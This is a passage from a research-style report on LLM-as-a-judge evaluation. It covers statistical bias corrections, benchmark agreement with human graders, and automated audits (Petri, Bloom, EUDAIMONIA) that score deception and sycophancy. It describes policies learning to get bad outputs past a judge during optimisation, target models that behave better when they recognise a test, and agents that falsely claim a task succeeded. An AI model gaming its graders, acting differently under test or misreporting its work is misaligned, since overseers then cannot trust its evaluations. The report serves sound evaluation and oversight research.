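Dividing the labels better between good and bad outputs helps somewhat. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of ten good and ten bad outputs, followed by more labels for whichever type adds more uncertainty. For this judge and a raw score of 0.80, about 140 of the 200 labels should go to good outputs. This is hard to arrange because nobody knows which outputs are good until someone has graded them.

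The condition in Lee and colleagues implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on each before Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone. This holds even with unlimited judge grading and a true rate of 50%, where the judge helps most. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

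Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, when they had eight models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have saved human labels on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and none would have on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

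Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6 (a J of only 0.2), the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

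Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, with people's labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which covers most of the possible range from 0 to 1. But a tenth of the data was only 41 to 49 votes, and the usual formula gives an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide from those votes alone. The judges, whose J values were between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore seem to have added little or no precision.

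The Rogan–Gladen correction can work well when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. GPT-5.4 judged the similarity with a J of 0.84, so the correction magnified errors only slightly.

### Calibrating once for several models

A PPI correction calibrated on one set of outputs can't be reused for every model to save the cost of human labels, because the judge's average error depends on how good the outputs are. Suppose 25% of the calibration outputs are good. The example judge passes 45% of all the calibration outputs, so its average error is 20 percentage points. If a new model has a raw score of 0.60 and a true rate of 0.50, subtracting that error gives 0.40.

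Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.50 here, which is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer it despite its wider intervals. It assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one set of outputs to the next. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break this assumption.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated what happens when the judge's J differs between two models. One model was truly five points better than the other, and the judge had a J of 0.3 on the weaker model. As J on the better model rose, the shared correction became increasingly biased. Once the two J values differed by 0.3, the corrected scores were further from the truth than the raw scores. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed reliable throughout.

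Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key determined which answers were actually correct. For the shared correction, Fiedler calibrated the judges on Qwen's answers and used that calibration for both models. The last four columns show Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's.

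| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |

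In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen by about five points, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind under one judge and 22 points behind under the other. Both 95% intervals for the difference were entirely below zero. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Under the shared correction, Gemma 3's lower pass rate counted as evidence of worse answers, so its accuracy was estimated at 24% when it was 77%.

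Fiedler gives a formula for this bias. With θ as the accuracy of the model that has no calibration of its own, it is

bias = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] ÷ J

where the differences are that model's values minus the calibrated model's, and J is the calibrated model's. For Gemma 3 in biology under Mistral Large this comes to about −0.46, most of the actual error of −0.52.

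Applying the same correction to both scores can't fix a comparison that has the wrong sign. Subtracting one corrected score from the other cancels the specificity terms and leaves the raw gap divided by J, so the correction makes any wrong-signed gap larger, as it did in all four rows of the table.

Calibrating separately for each model didn't fix the Rogan–Gladen correction in biology. Under Mistral Large, it estimated the gap at −0.002, with an interval from −0.64 to +0.53. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size by a factor of about three.

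Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference. That would have given a clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the intervals for the difference included zero and the shared correction still turned a near tie into a significant lead for Qwen. Raw scores can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overrated each model by 39 points, so the errors cancelled and the estimated gap between the models was almost exactly right.

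Fiedler's reporting advice goes further than that of Lee and colleagues. Fiedler recommends that researchers state which correction they used, the size of the calibration set and the model it came from, and give intervals for sensitivity, specificity and J. When these look bad, researchers should weaken the claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result. This advice seems sensible, although the case study covers only two fairly small models and multiple-choice questions.

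### Calibration before optimisation

Optimisation effectively turns a policy into a different model, and even a change in the graded model's prompt may alter the judge's errors. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, under six prompt conditions. An automatic scorer, part fixed rules and part language model, looked for unsupported claims. It agreed with a reference rater on 92% of responses, but the share of sound responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 3% under one prompt to 33% under another.

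With 48 responses per prompt, this spread could be due to chance, and the reference rater was also a language model. A larger check on 300 matched cases gave firmer evidence. One prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt when measured by the scorer, but by only 2.3 points when measured by the reference rater.

Optimisation is more worrying than an ordinary change of prompt, because it favours whatever the judge passes, including bad outputs. The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. A team calibrates the example judge before optimisation, when its sensitivity is 0.9, its specificity is 0.7 and the true rate is 0.50. The raw score is 0.60, and Rogan–Gladen correctly turns it into 0.50. During optimisation the policy learns a style that gets more of its bad outputs past the judge. Specificity falls to 0.5, while sensitivity and true quality stay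 the same. The raw score is now

0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.70

and the old correction gives

(0.70 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67

The policy hasn't improved, but the raw score rises by 10 points and the corrected score by 17. PPI with the old labels subtracts the same 10 points as before and gives 0.60, also a gain of 10 points. Grading more outputs with the judge only narrows the interval around the wrong estimate.

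The team therefore needs people to grade a random sample of the optimised policy's own outputs. With the new specificity of 0.5, J is 0.4 and Rogan–Gladen gives (0.70 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ 0.4 = 0.50. PPI with fresh labels subtracts 20 points and also gives 0.50. PPI++ is the better choice at this stage because its margin with 200 fresh labels is still about ±0.06, while the fall in J has widened the Rogan–Gladen margin to about ±0.16.

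A cheaper option is to check whether the old calibration still holds on a small fresh sample. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose doing this for every new policy by testing whether the calibrated judge's average error on the sample is zero. They calibrated a judge on one policy's answers to Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-5 in place of human graders, and checked the calibration on four other policies. It held for three, including one with a new prompt, but failed for a deliberately unhelpful policy, which the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31.

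None of those policies had been optimised against the judge, and an error of 0.31 is easy to detect. In the illustration, the judge's average error grows by only 0.10. Even if the team knew the old error exactly, it would need about 200 fresh labels for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With that many labels, it might as well estimate the policy's quality directly.

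## Studies that compare judges with human graders

Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 let us compare how well judges agree with people and how well people agree with each other. The best judge does as well as human graders at checking research reports against specific criteria. Judges agree with physicians on medical advice slightly more than physicians agree with each other, but physicians disagree a lot. Judges do somewhat worse than experts at comparing pieces of professional work, and little better than chance at choosing between research proposals in AI safety.

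### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health worker, and 48,562 different criteria for grading the model's reply. Physicians wrote the rubrics for particular conversations and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 judges which criteria a reply meets. The score is the total points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total, as Hisada, Orimo and colleagues explain in *JHealthBench-L* (2026).

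OpenAI also had physicians grade replies to check the judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these grades. The 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. Nearly all cases had verdicts from two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The cases cover only 34 "consensus" criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. The check therefore leaves out the criteria for single conversations, which make up nearly all of the 48,562.

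Because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", a judge that passed every reply would agree with a physician about as often as another physician does. HealthBench therefore uses macro-F1, which is the average of two scores:

F1(met) = 2a ÷ (2a + d)

F1(not met) = 2b ÷ (2b + d)

Here a is the share of cases that both graders mark as met, b is the share that both mark as not met, and d is the share on which they disagree. The physicians' rates imply that a is about 66% and b about 12%, which gives F1 scores of 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", and a macro-F1 of 0.68. The judge that passes everything gets 0.87 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also uses macro-F1 because it gives both verdicts equal weight, however rare one of them is.

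GPT-4.1 scored a macro-F1 of 0.709 in OpenAI's check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries, repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples and found 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for the physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a way to build open medical models, reports 0.698 for the open model Gemma 4 31B on all 29,511 cases, against 0.672 for the physicians.

Both judges therefore did a little better than the average physician. A judge can match individual physicians well just by predicting the majority verdict, so this doesn't mean that the judges have better medical judgement. The average also hides how much physicians' agreement with each other varies by topic, from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes.

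Some studies set a pass mark in advance, and the choice of pass mark affects whether a small sample makes passing easier or harder. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts its judge if the 95% interval around the judge's macro-F1 includes the physicians' average, among other ways to pass. A small sample widens this interval, which makes passing easier. In the replacement tests, by contrast, a judge with too little data fails.

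Judges that agree with physicians about equally well can still give different scores. *MeditronFO* compared its own grader's scores for one model with the scores OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The difference varied by type of criterion, so no single adjustment could convert one set of scores into the other. The paper therefore compares models only when the same grader scored them.

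*HealthBench Professional*, a later version of HealthBench, uses conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT, and at least three physicians wrote and revised the rubrics. Hisada and colleagues made another version by adapting 79 of the original consultations for Japan. They found that changing only the drug's name in one criterion about a cough syrup would have made it penalise an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. An agreement study would not detect this problem, because a judge could agree perfectly with people on whether a reply met the criterion and the score would still be wrong.

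One study compared adapted rubrics with a plain machine translation. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, while grading again changed 7.3%. The ranking of 18 models stayed roughly the same, so anyone looking only at the ranking would have missed the errors.

### RuVerBench

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on agent outputs, which are much longer than HealthBench replies. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each with one output, one criterion and a human verdict. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 cases, averaging 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and transcripts of coding agents in the other 843, averaging 49,400 tokens.

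A hired team and an internal group labelled every case separately. They agreed on 90.4% of cases (kappa 0.81), and the researchers then rechecked the disagreements to settle a final label. The results apply only to clear criteria, because the researchers had first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information that gives no date.

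Peng and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on a scale where guessing gets 50. Some of the results were:

| Grader | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.3 | 70.8 |
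| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The comparison favours the human graders. When the two human groups agreed, their shared label became the final label, so people could be marked wrong only on the 9.6% of cases where the groups disagreed, and even then one group had to be right. A judge could be marked wrong on any case, including those where both groups had made the same mistake.

Stronger models matched human graders on clear criteria for research reports and nearly matched them on coding transcripts, but no judge was best at both. GPT-5.4 came within about a point of the human graders on coding and was three points below them on reports. Using a small model to save money is risky. Qwen3.5-35B was only five points below the human graders on reports but about twenty points below them on transcripts.

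Peng and colleagues read the strong judges' mistakes and found two main types. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as if it were enough. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key, and the agent refuses but quotes the hidden instruction that forbids it. The criterion requires the agent to keep its instructions private, yet the judge passes the response because the agent refused. Judges also made the opposite mistake of adding requirements that weren't in the criterion, such as particular wording. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding and too lenient on reports, so a judge's tendency in one domain doesn't carry over to another.

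The three best-known judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) mostly made different mistakes. On average, their errors overlapped by 16% on reports and 21% on transcripts. This suggests that a panel of different models could correct many of each model's mistakes. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped less. Nearly all the benefit came from the first three to five votes, because further votes can't fix a mistake the judge makes every time.

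The researchers tried other set-ups with six models on a fifth of the cases. Putting four or five criteria into one call lowered every model's score on coding transcripts, often by ten points or more. The effect on research reports was small and mixed. Autorubric's separate call for each criterion therefore seems worthwhile for transcripts, but perhaps not for reports.

Telling the judge to be strict had no consistent effect. On coding transcripts, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These tests used only about 170 cases, so some of the difference may be noise, but it is still worth measuring the effect of any change to a judge's prompt.

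### GDPval

Some work is hard to break into separate criteria. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare whole pieces of work from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average and involve files such as spreadsheets, slide decks and designs. An expert from the same occupation sees the request and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the researchers trained an automatic grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons on 220 public tasks.

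A preference for the model's work scores 1, a tie scores 0.5 and a preference for the human's work scores 0. Agreement on one sample is 1 minus the absolute difference between two graders' scores, so a tie and a win give an agreement of 0.5. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the automatic grader and an expert.

A grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%, so the experts were at most about 21 points above that baseline. The automatic grader fell about five points short of the experts, which is roughly a quarter of that margin. The comparison also leaves out 12 tasks that the grader couldn't assess reliably, some of them because it had no internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't treat the grader as a full substitute.

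### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judges on a task where even experts' initial scores are close to random. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

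Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

The human figure of 77% is an estimate. The two proposals in a pair often came from different questions, so sometimes no second researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues instead took a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which proposal scored higher. They excluded ties, leaving 85 pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

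The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Fable 5's result is only narrowly better than chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance here, although Baig and colleagues place both at the frontier on general agent benchmarks.

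The models erred partly because they used the wrong criterion. Like the researchers, they had been instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations seemed to rely on that criterion, compared with 5% for other pairs. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it agreed with the experts on only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. This is a very small sample, but using the wrong criterion is probably easier to fix than being unable to recognise good research.

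Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE measures whether a judge's choices match researchers' preferences, not whether they predict which research would succeed. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from differences in how people weighed importance, novelty and feasibility, and 17% from one researcher misreading the proposal. Experiments could settle some of the factual disagreements, and might show that the experts who lost the argument were right.

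*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) instead scored models on experimental results. A model designed experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. This result is compatible with TASTE's low scores, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing between problems. But it means that TASTE's low scores don't show a general lack of research ability.

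### What makes agreement high or low

Specific criteria help people agree. People agreed on 90% of RuVerBench's verdicts, which concern single, checkable requirements, but only 71% of the time on whole pieces of work in GDPval. Splitting a judgement into yes-or-no questions isn't enough, though, since HealthBench does this and its physicians still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify HealthBench's consensus criteria, and by majority vote 70% asked for a value judgement. Physicians disagreed slightly more on these criteria, but the wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

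Physicians tagged some of the conversations by whether they involved uncertainty and whether more information could have resolved it. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13% both where medicine had no clear answer and where there was no uncertainty. So a benchmark can include difficult medical questions and still get good agreement, as long as the conversations contain the relevant facts. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement depended on the particular combination of reply, criterion and physician.

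Length seems to make grading harder for both people and judges. In RuVerBench, the human score was four points lower on transcripts than on reports, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was eight points lower. These drops can't be attributed to length alone, because transcripts are also a different kind of text. To check a criterion about tool use, a grader may have to follow failed attempts and later repairs across the whole transcript.

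Agreement between judges and human graders tends to be low on tasks that need expertise, partly because the experts disagree with each other. The experts who wrote GDPval's tasks had an average of 14 years of experience, and its graders came from the same occupations, but those graders often disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more on cases in their own specialty, but they had to infer specialties from the cases each physician graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

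Comparing raw agreement rates can be misleading when one study's labels are more skewed than another's. In the Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, slightly less than in the original. But they agreed considerably better after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.51, compared with the roughly 0.36 implied by the original physicians' rates. The figures imply that chance agreement was about 50% in the Japanese version and about 65% in the original, where most verdicts were "met".

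The choice of which cases to keep also affects the human figure. Baig and colleagues raised it from 53% to 77% by adding discussions and then keeping only confident, clear-cut preferences, and RuVerBench left out ambiguous criteria. Both choices are reasonable, because a benchmark needs labels that people can defend. But a team that uses a judge on all its outputs will also have unclear cases, on which both the judge and human graders are likely to do worse.

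### Known judge biases

Judges that compare two outputs can still be swayed by which comes first. GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts in 2023 were an early example. In TASTE, swapping the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which cancels a preference for either position. Even so, the models that changed their answers most tended to be the least accurate, so a large change is a useful warning that the judge can't reliably tell which output is better.

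**Own outputs.** GDPval's automatic grader, itself an OpenAI model, agreed with experts less often on work from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. The drop is partly due to the quality of the work, because experts also agree with each other less when a model's work is good and harder to tell apart from a professional's. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on models from other companies, as it would if the grader favoured OpenAI models. The agreement rates alone don't show whether its mistakes were in those models' favour.

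A judge's bias toward longer replies is harder to measure with a rubric, because a longer reply has more chances to meet the positive criteria and may deserve its higher score. LLM Reference, a site that lists benchmark results, gives the length-adjusted score as the standard one for *HealthBench Professional*. This adjustment discourages padding, but doesn't show whether longer replies scored higher because of the judge's bias or the rubric's criteria. To find out, a researcher would have to lengthen replies without adding anything useful and check whether the judge's verdicts on the same criteria change.

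TASTE's judges gave too much weight to the question, and the judge in the secret-key example to the refusal. In both cases the judge replaced the criterion with one that was easier to check. Showing TASTE's judges examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others, and some judges used the examples to infer which techniques particular researchers liked.

### Outputs that the judge has selected

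All four benchmarks measure agreement on a fixed sample of outputs, so they can't show how a judge's agreement with people changes as a team keeps selecting outputs the judge scores highly. This is true even of TASTE, whose proposals had already been through several rounds of selection by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the judges tested. Agreement already varies with the outputs being graded, and in GDPval it was highest for the weakest models. Selecting outputs by the judge's verdict makes agreement vary much more, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

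Suppose a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 94.7%, equal to Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy on research reports, and only one output in ten meets a difficult criterion. On a random sample, the judge is right 94.7% of the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, it passes about 95 of the 100 that meet the criterion and 48 of the 900 that don't. About a third of the outputs it passes are therefore failures. If sensitivity and specificity were both 89.4%, GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy on coding transcripts, more than half of the passed outputs would be failures.

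Human graders with the same error rates would have the same problem in a single round of selection. But an optimiser repeats the selection many times using the same judge, which can also raise the judge's error rates.

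## Judges that score deception, sycophancy and other conduct

Judges can also grade a model's conduct, such as whether it deceives or flatters its users. The evidence may be one sentence in a long conversation. If an agent writes that it has checked the refund rules, the judge has to search the earlier tool calls to see whether the agent opened them. A quality rubric adds up points over the whole output, but a conduct judge may score the worst moment in a transcript, because honest messages don't cancel out a lie. Scoring the worst moment makes false alarms more likely in longer conversations. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of honest replies and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 23% of honest conversations with five replies.

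### Defining the trait

Suppose an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked when the booking ended in an error. Whether this is deception depends on the definition. Anthropic, which launched the auditing tool Petri in October 2025, describes deception as giving false information to achieve the model's objectives or avoid detection, so the judge has to work out what the agent was trying to do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines it as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. By that definition, the judge needs evidence that the agent had noticed the error.

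Petri's definition of sycophancy includes both putting agreement above accuracy and giving excessive praise. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, scores these separately as deference and flattery. Across 26 models, the two rates correlated at only 0.58, so a single sycophancy score can hide which problem a model has.

Huang and colleagues also ask the judge about specific conduct rather than manipulation in general. One of their nine requirements forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. They developed the requirements with psychologists and trust-and-safety staff, and acknowledge that not everyone shares the values behind them.

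### Rare conduct and false flags

When misconduct is rare, a judge's flags are much less reliable than its error rates suggest. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the judge flags 95% of the deceptive ones (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the honest ones unflagged (its specificity). It would then flag 95 deceptive transcripts and 495 honest ones, so only about 16% of its flags would be correct.

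| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. The judge also makes deception look almost six times as common as it is. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the share of flagged transcripts would fall only from 5.9% to 5.45%.

Raising specificity to 99% would make about half of the flags correct, while perfect sensitivity would make only 17% correct.

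The flags are still useful for deciding what to read. Someone who reads the 590 flagged transcripts will find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. A second judge with the same error rates could narrow the 590 to about 115, of which 90 would be deceptive, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. In practice, both judges are likely to misjudge the same ambiguous transcripts.

The rarity of deception also makes the judge hard to validate. A random sample of 200 transcripts would contain about two deceptive ones, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Researchers can add suspicious transcripts to the sample, but a much larger share of the judge's flags will then be correct than in ordinary use.

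To find natural examples, Huang and colleagues had to search 1.4 million English opening messages from WildChat, a public set of real ChatGPT conversations. A first filter kept about 561,000 that looked like casual chat. Three judges of increasing strength then checked for replies that broke a requirement, which left 1,047 candidates. That count doesn't show how common such replies are, because each filter may have thrown out real cases.

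### How automated audits work

An automated audit creates situations in which misconduct is more likely. In Petri, a researcher writes a seed instruction, such as a request to test whether a model will hide a mistake from its employer. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the tools, while the target model responds. The auditor can change its approach midway, or roll the conversation back and try something else. Finally, a judge model reads the whole transcript, scores it on several dimensions and cites the passages that show concerning behaviour (*Scorer*, Petri documentation). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

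Bloom, a later tool that Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bloom*, measures one chosen behaviour in depth. It works in four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, and any example transcripts, and works out what to look for.
2. A model writes many scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. A model acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and any tools.
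4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. A second judge summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. This rate depends on the scenarios as well as the target model. When GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, Bloom barely elicited one trait that it elicited easily with other models in that role.

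Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses 181 seed instructions, two auditors and three judges from different companies, which gives 1,086 scores for each target model. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour. A mean deception score of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that the model deceives 5% of its users.

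A target may also behave better because it recognises the test. Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, which reduced signs of such recognition by a median of 47% for Claude models. But some targets then overlooked the subtler opportunities to misbehave. A judge can correctly find no misconduct in such a transcript, even though the scenario didn't test whether the target would knowingly pass up the opportunity.

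### How well the audits' judges match people

Anthropic's announcements of Petri and Petri 2.0 give no figure for agreement between the judge and human labels. They recommend reading transcripts alongside the scores.

To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Spearman correlation measures how closely two graders' rankings of the transcripts agree, where 1 means an identical order.

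With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the judge can distinguish strong cases from weak ones in general, but the check provides little evidence about any one behaviour because each has only three or four transcripts. Gupta and colleagues had also used mistakes by these same two Claude models to refine the judge's instructions, which probably helped the models.

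A judge could also rank every transcript correctly but score each one two points too high, which would push many transcripts over the threshold of 7 and inflate the elicitation rate. To check for this kind of problem, Gupta and colleagues grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched the human labels most often in the low and high groups, which is more reassuring for clear cases than for borderline ones.

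The researchers also checked Bloom against known differences between models instead of human labels. They gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways, then ran Bloom on these models and on the same models without the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for every behaviour except self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often. This is strong evidence that Bloom can detect conduct that a model shows consistently, but a model that deceives once in a hundred conversations would be a much harder test.

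### EUDAIMONIA's two checks

*EUDAIMONIA*, first released in May 2026, tests conduct on opening messages that real users wrote or that models adapted from real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 decides whether each reply breaks a particular requirement. To check these decisions, three pairs of people each labelled a different set of 30 replies, giving 90 replies with two human labels each.

The judge agreed with people on 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). The kappa between people comes from only 90 comparisons and has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.90. So the study rules out a judge close to guessing, but it can't show whether the judge is as good as a person or moderately worse. The judge's kappa with individual people ranged from 0.43 to 0.86. The study also has only two labels per reply, and the replacement tests need at least three.

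Huang and colleagues then labelled 180 new replies, 20 for each requirement. People agreed with each other about as often as before (kappa 0.73), but the judges' kappa with people was 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. In the first study, it was 0.72 for both Claude and Gemini. The table gives percentage agreement for some of the requirements.

| Requirement | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
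|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invented personal details | 95.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| No deference | 80.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| No flattery | 90.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| No engagement hooks | 95.0 | 82.5 | 77.5 | 57.5 |
| All nine requirements | 86.7 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 71.7 |

An invented hobby or childhood is easy to spot, but flattery is harder because the judge has to decide whether the user's message deserves the praise. People mostly agreed about flattery, so the low scores for all three judges seem to reflect a weakness in the judges rather than a vague requirement. With 20 replies per row, though, small differences mean little.

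The choice of judge hardly changed the ranking of the models but changed their violation rates. Claude Opus 5.5 was scored as breaking 28.5% of the requirements when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and 41.2% when GPT-5.4 was. As on HealthBench, rates are comparable only when the same judge produced them.

### Separating the grader from the model

A low agreement figure doesn't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. It may be consistently harsh, which is easy to correct, or erratic, which isn't. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, proposed a way to tell these apart. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit a statistical model that explains each score as a sum of effects. Put together, its main terms are:

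score = baseline + grader + evaluated model + (grader × evaluated model) + item + (grader × item) + (grader's length preference × length)

The grader term measures how lenient a grader is overall, and the item term measures how easy a question is. The two combined terms show whether a grader favours a particular model or treats a particular question differently from other graders. All the terms add up to a value on a hidden continuous scale, and estimated cut-off points divide that scale into the scores graders give. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

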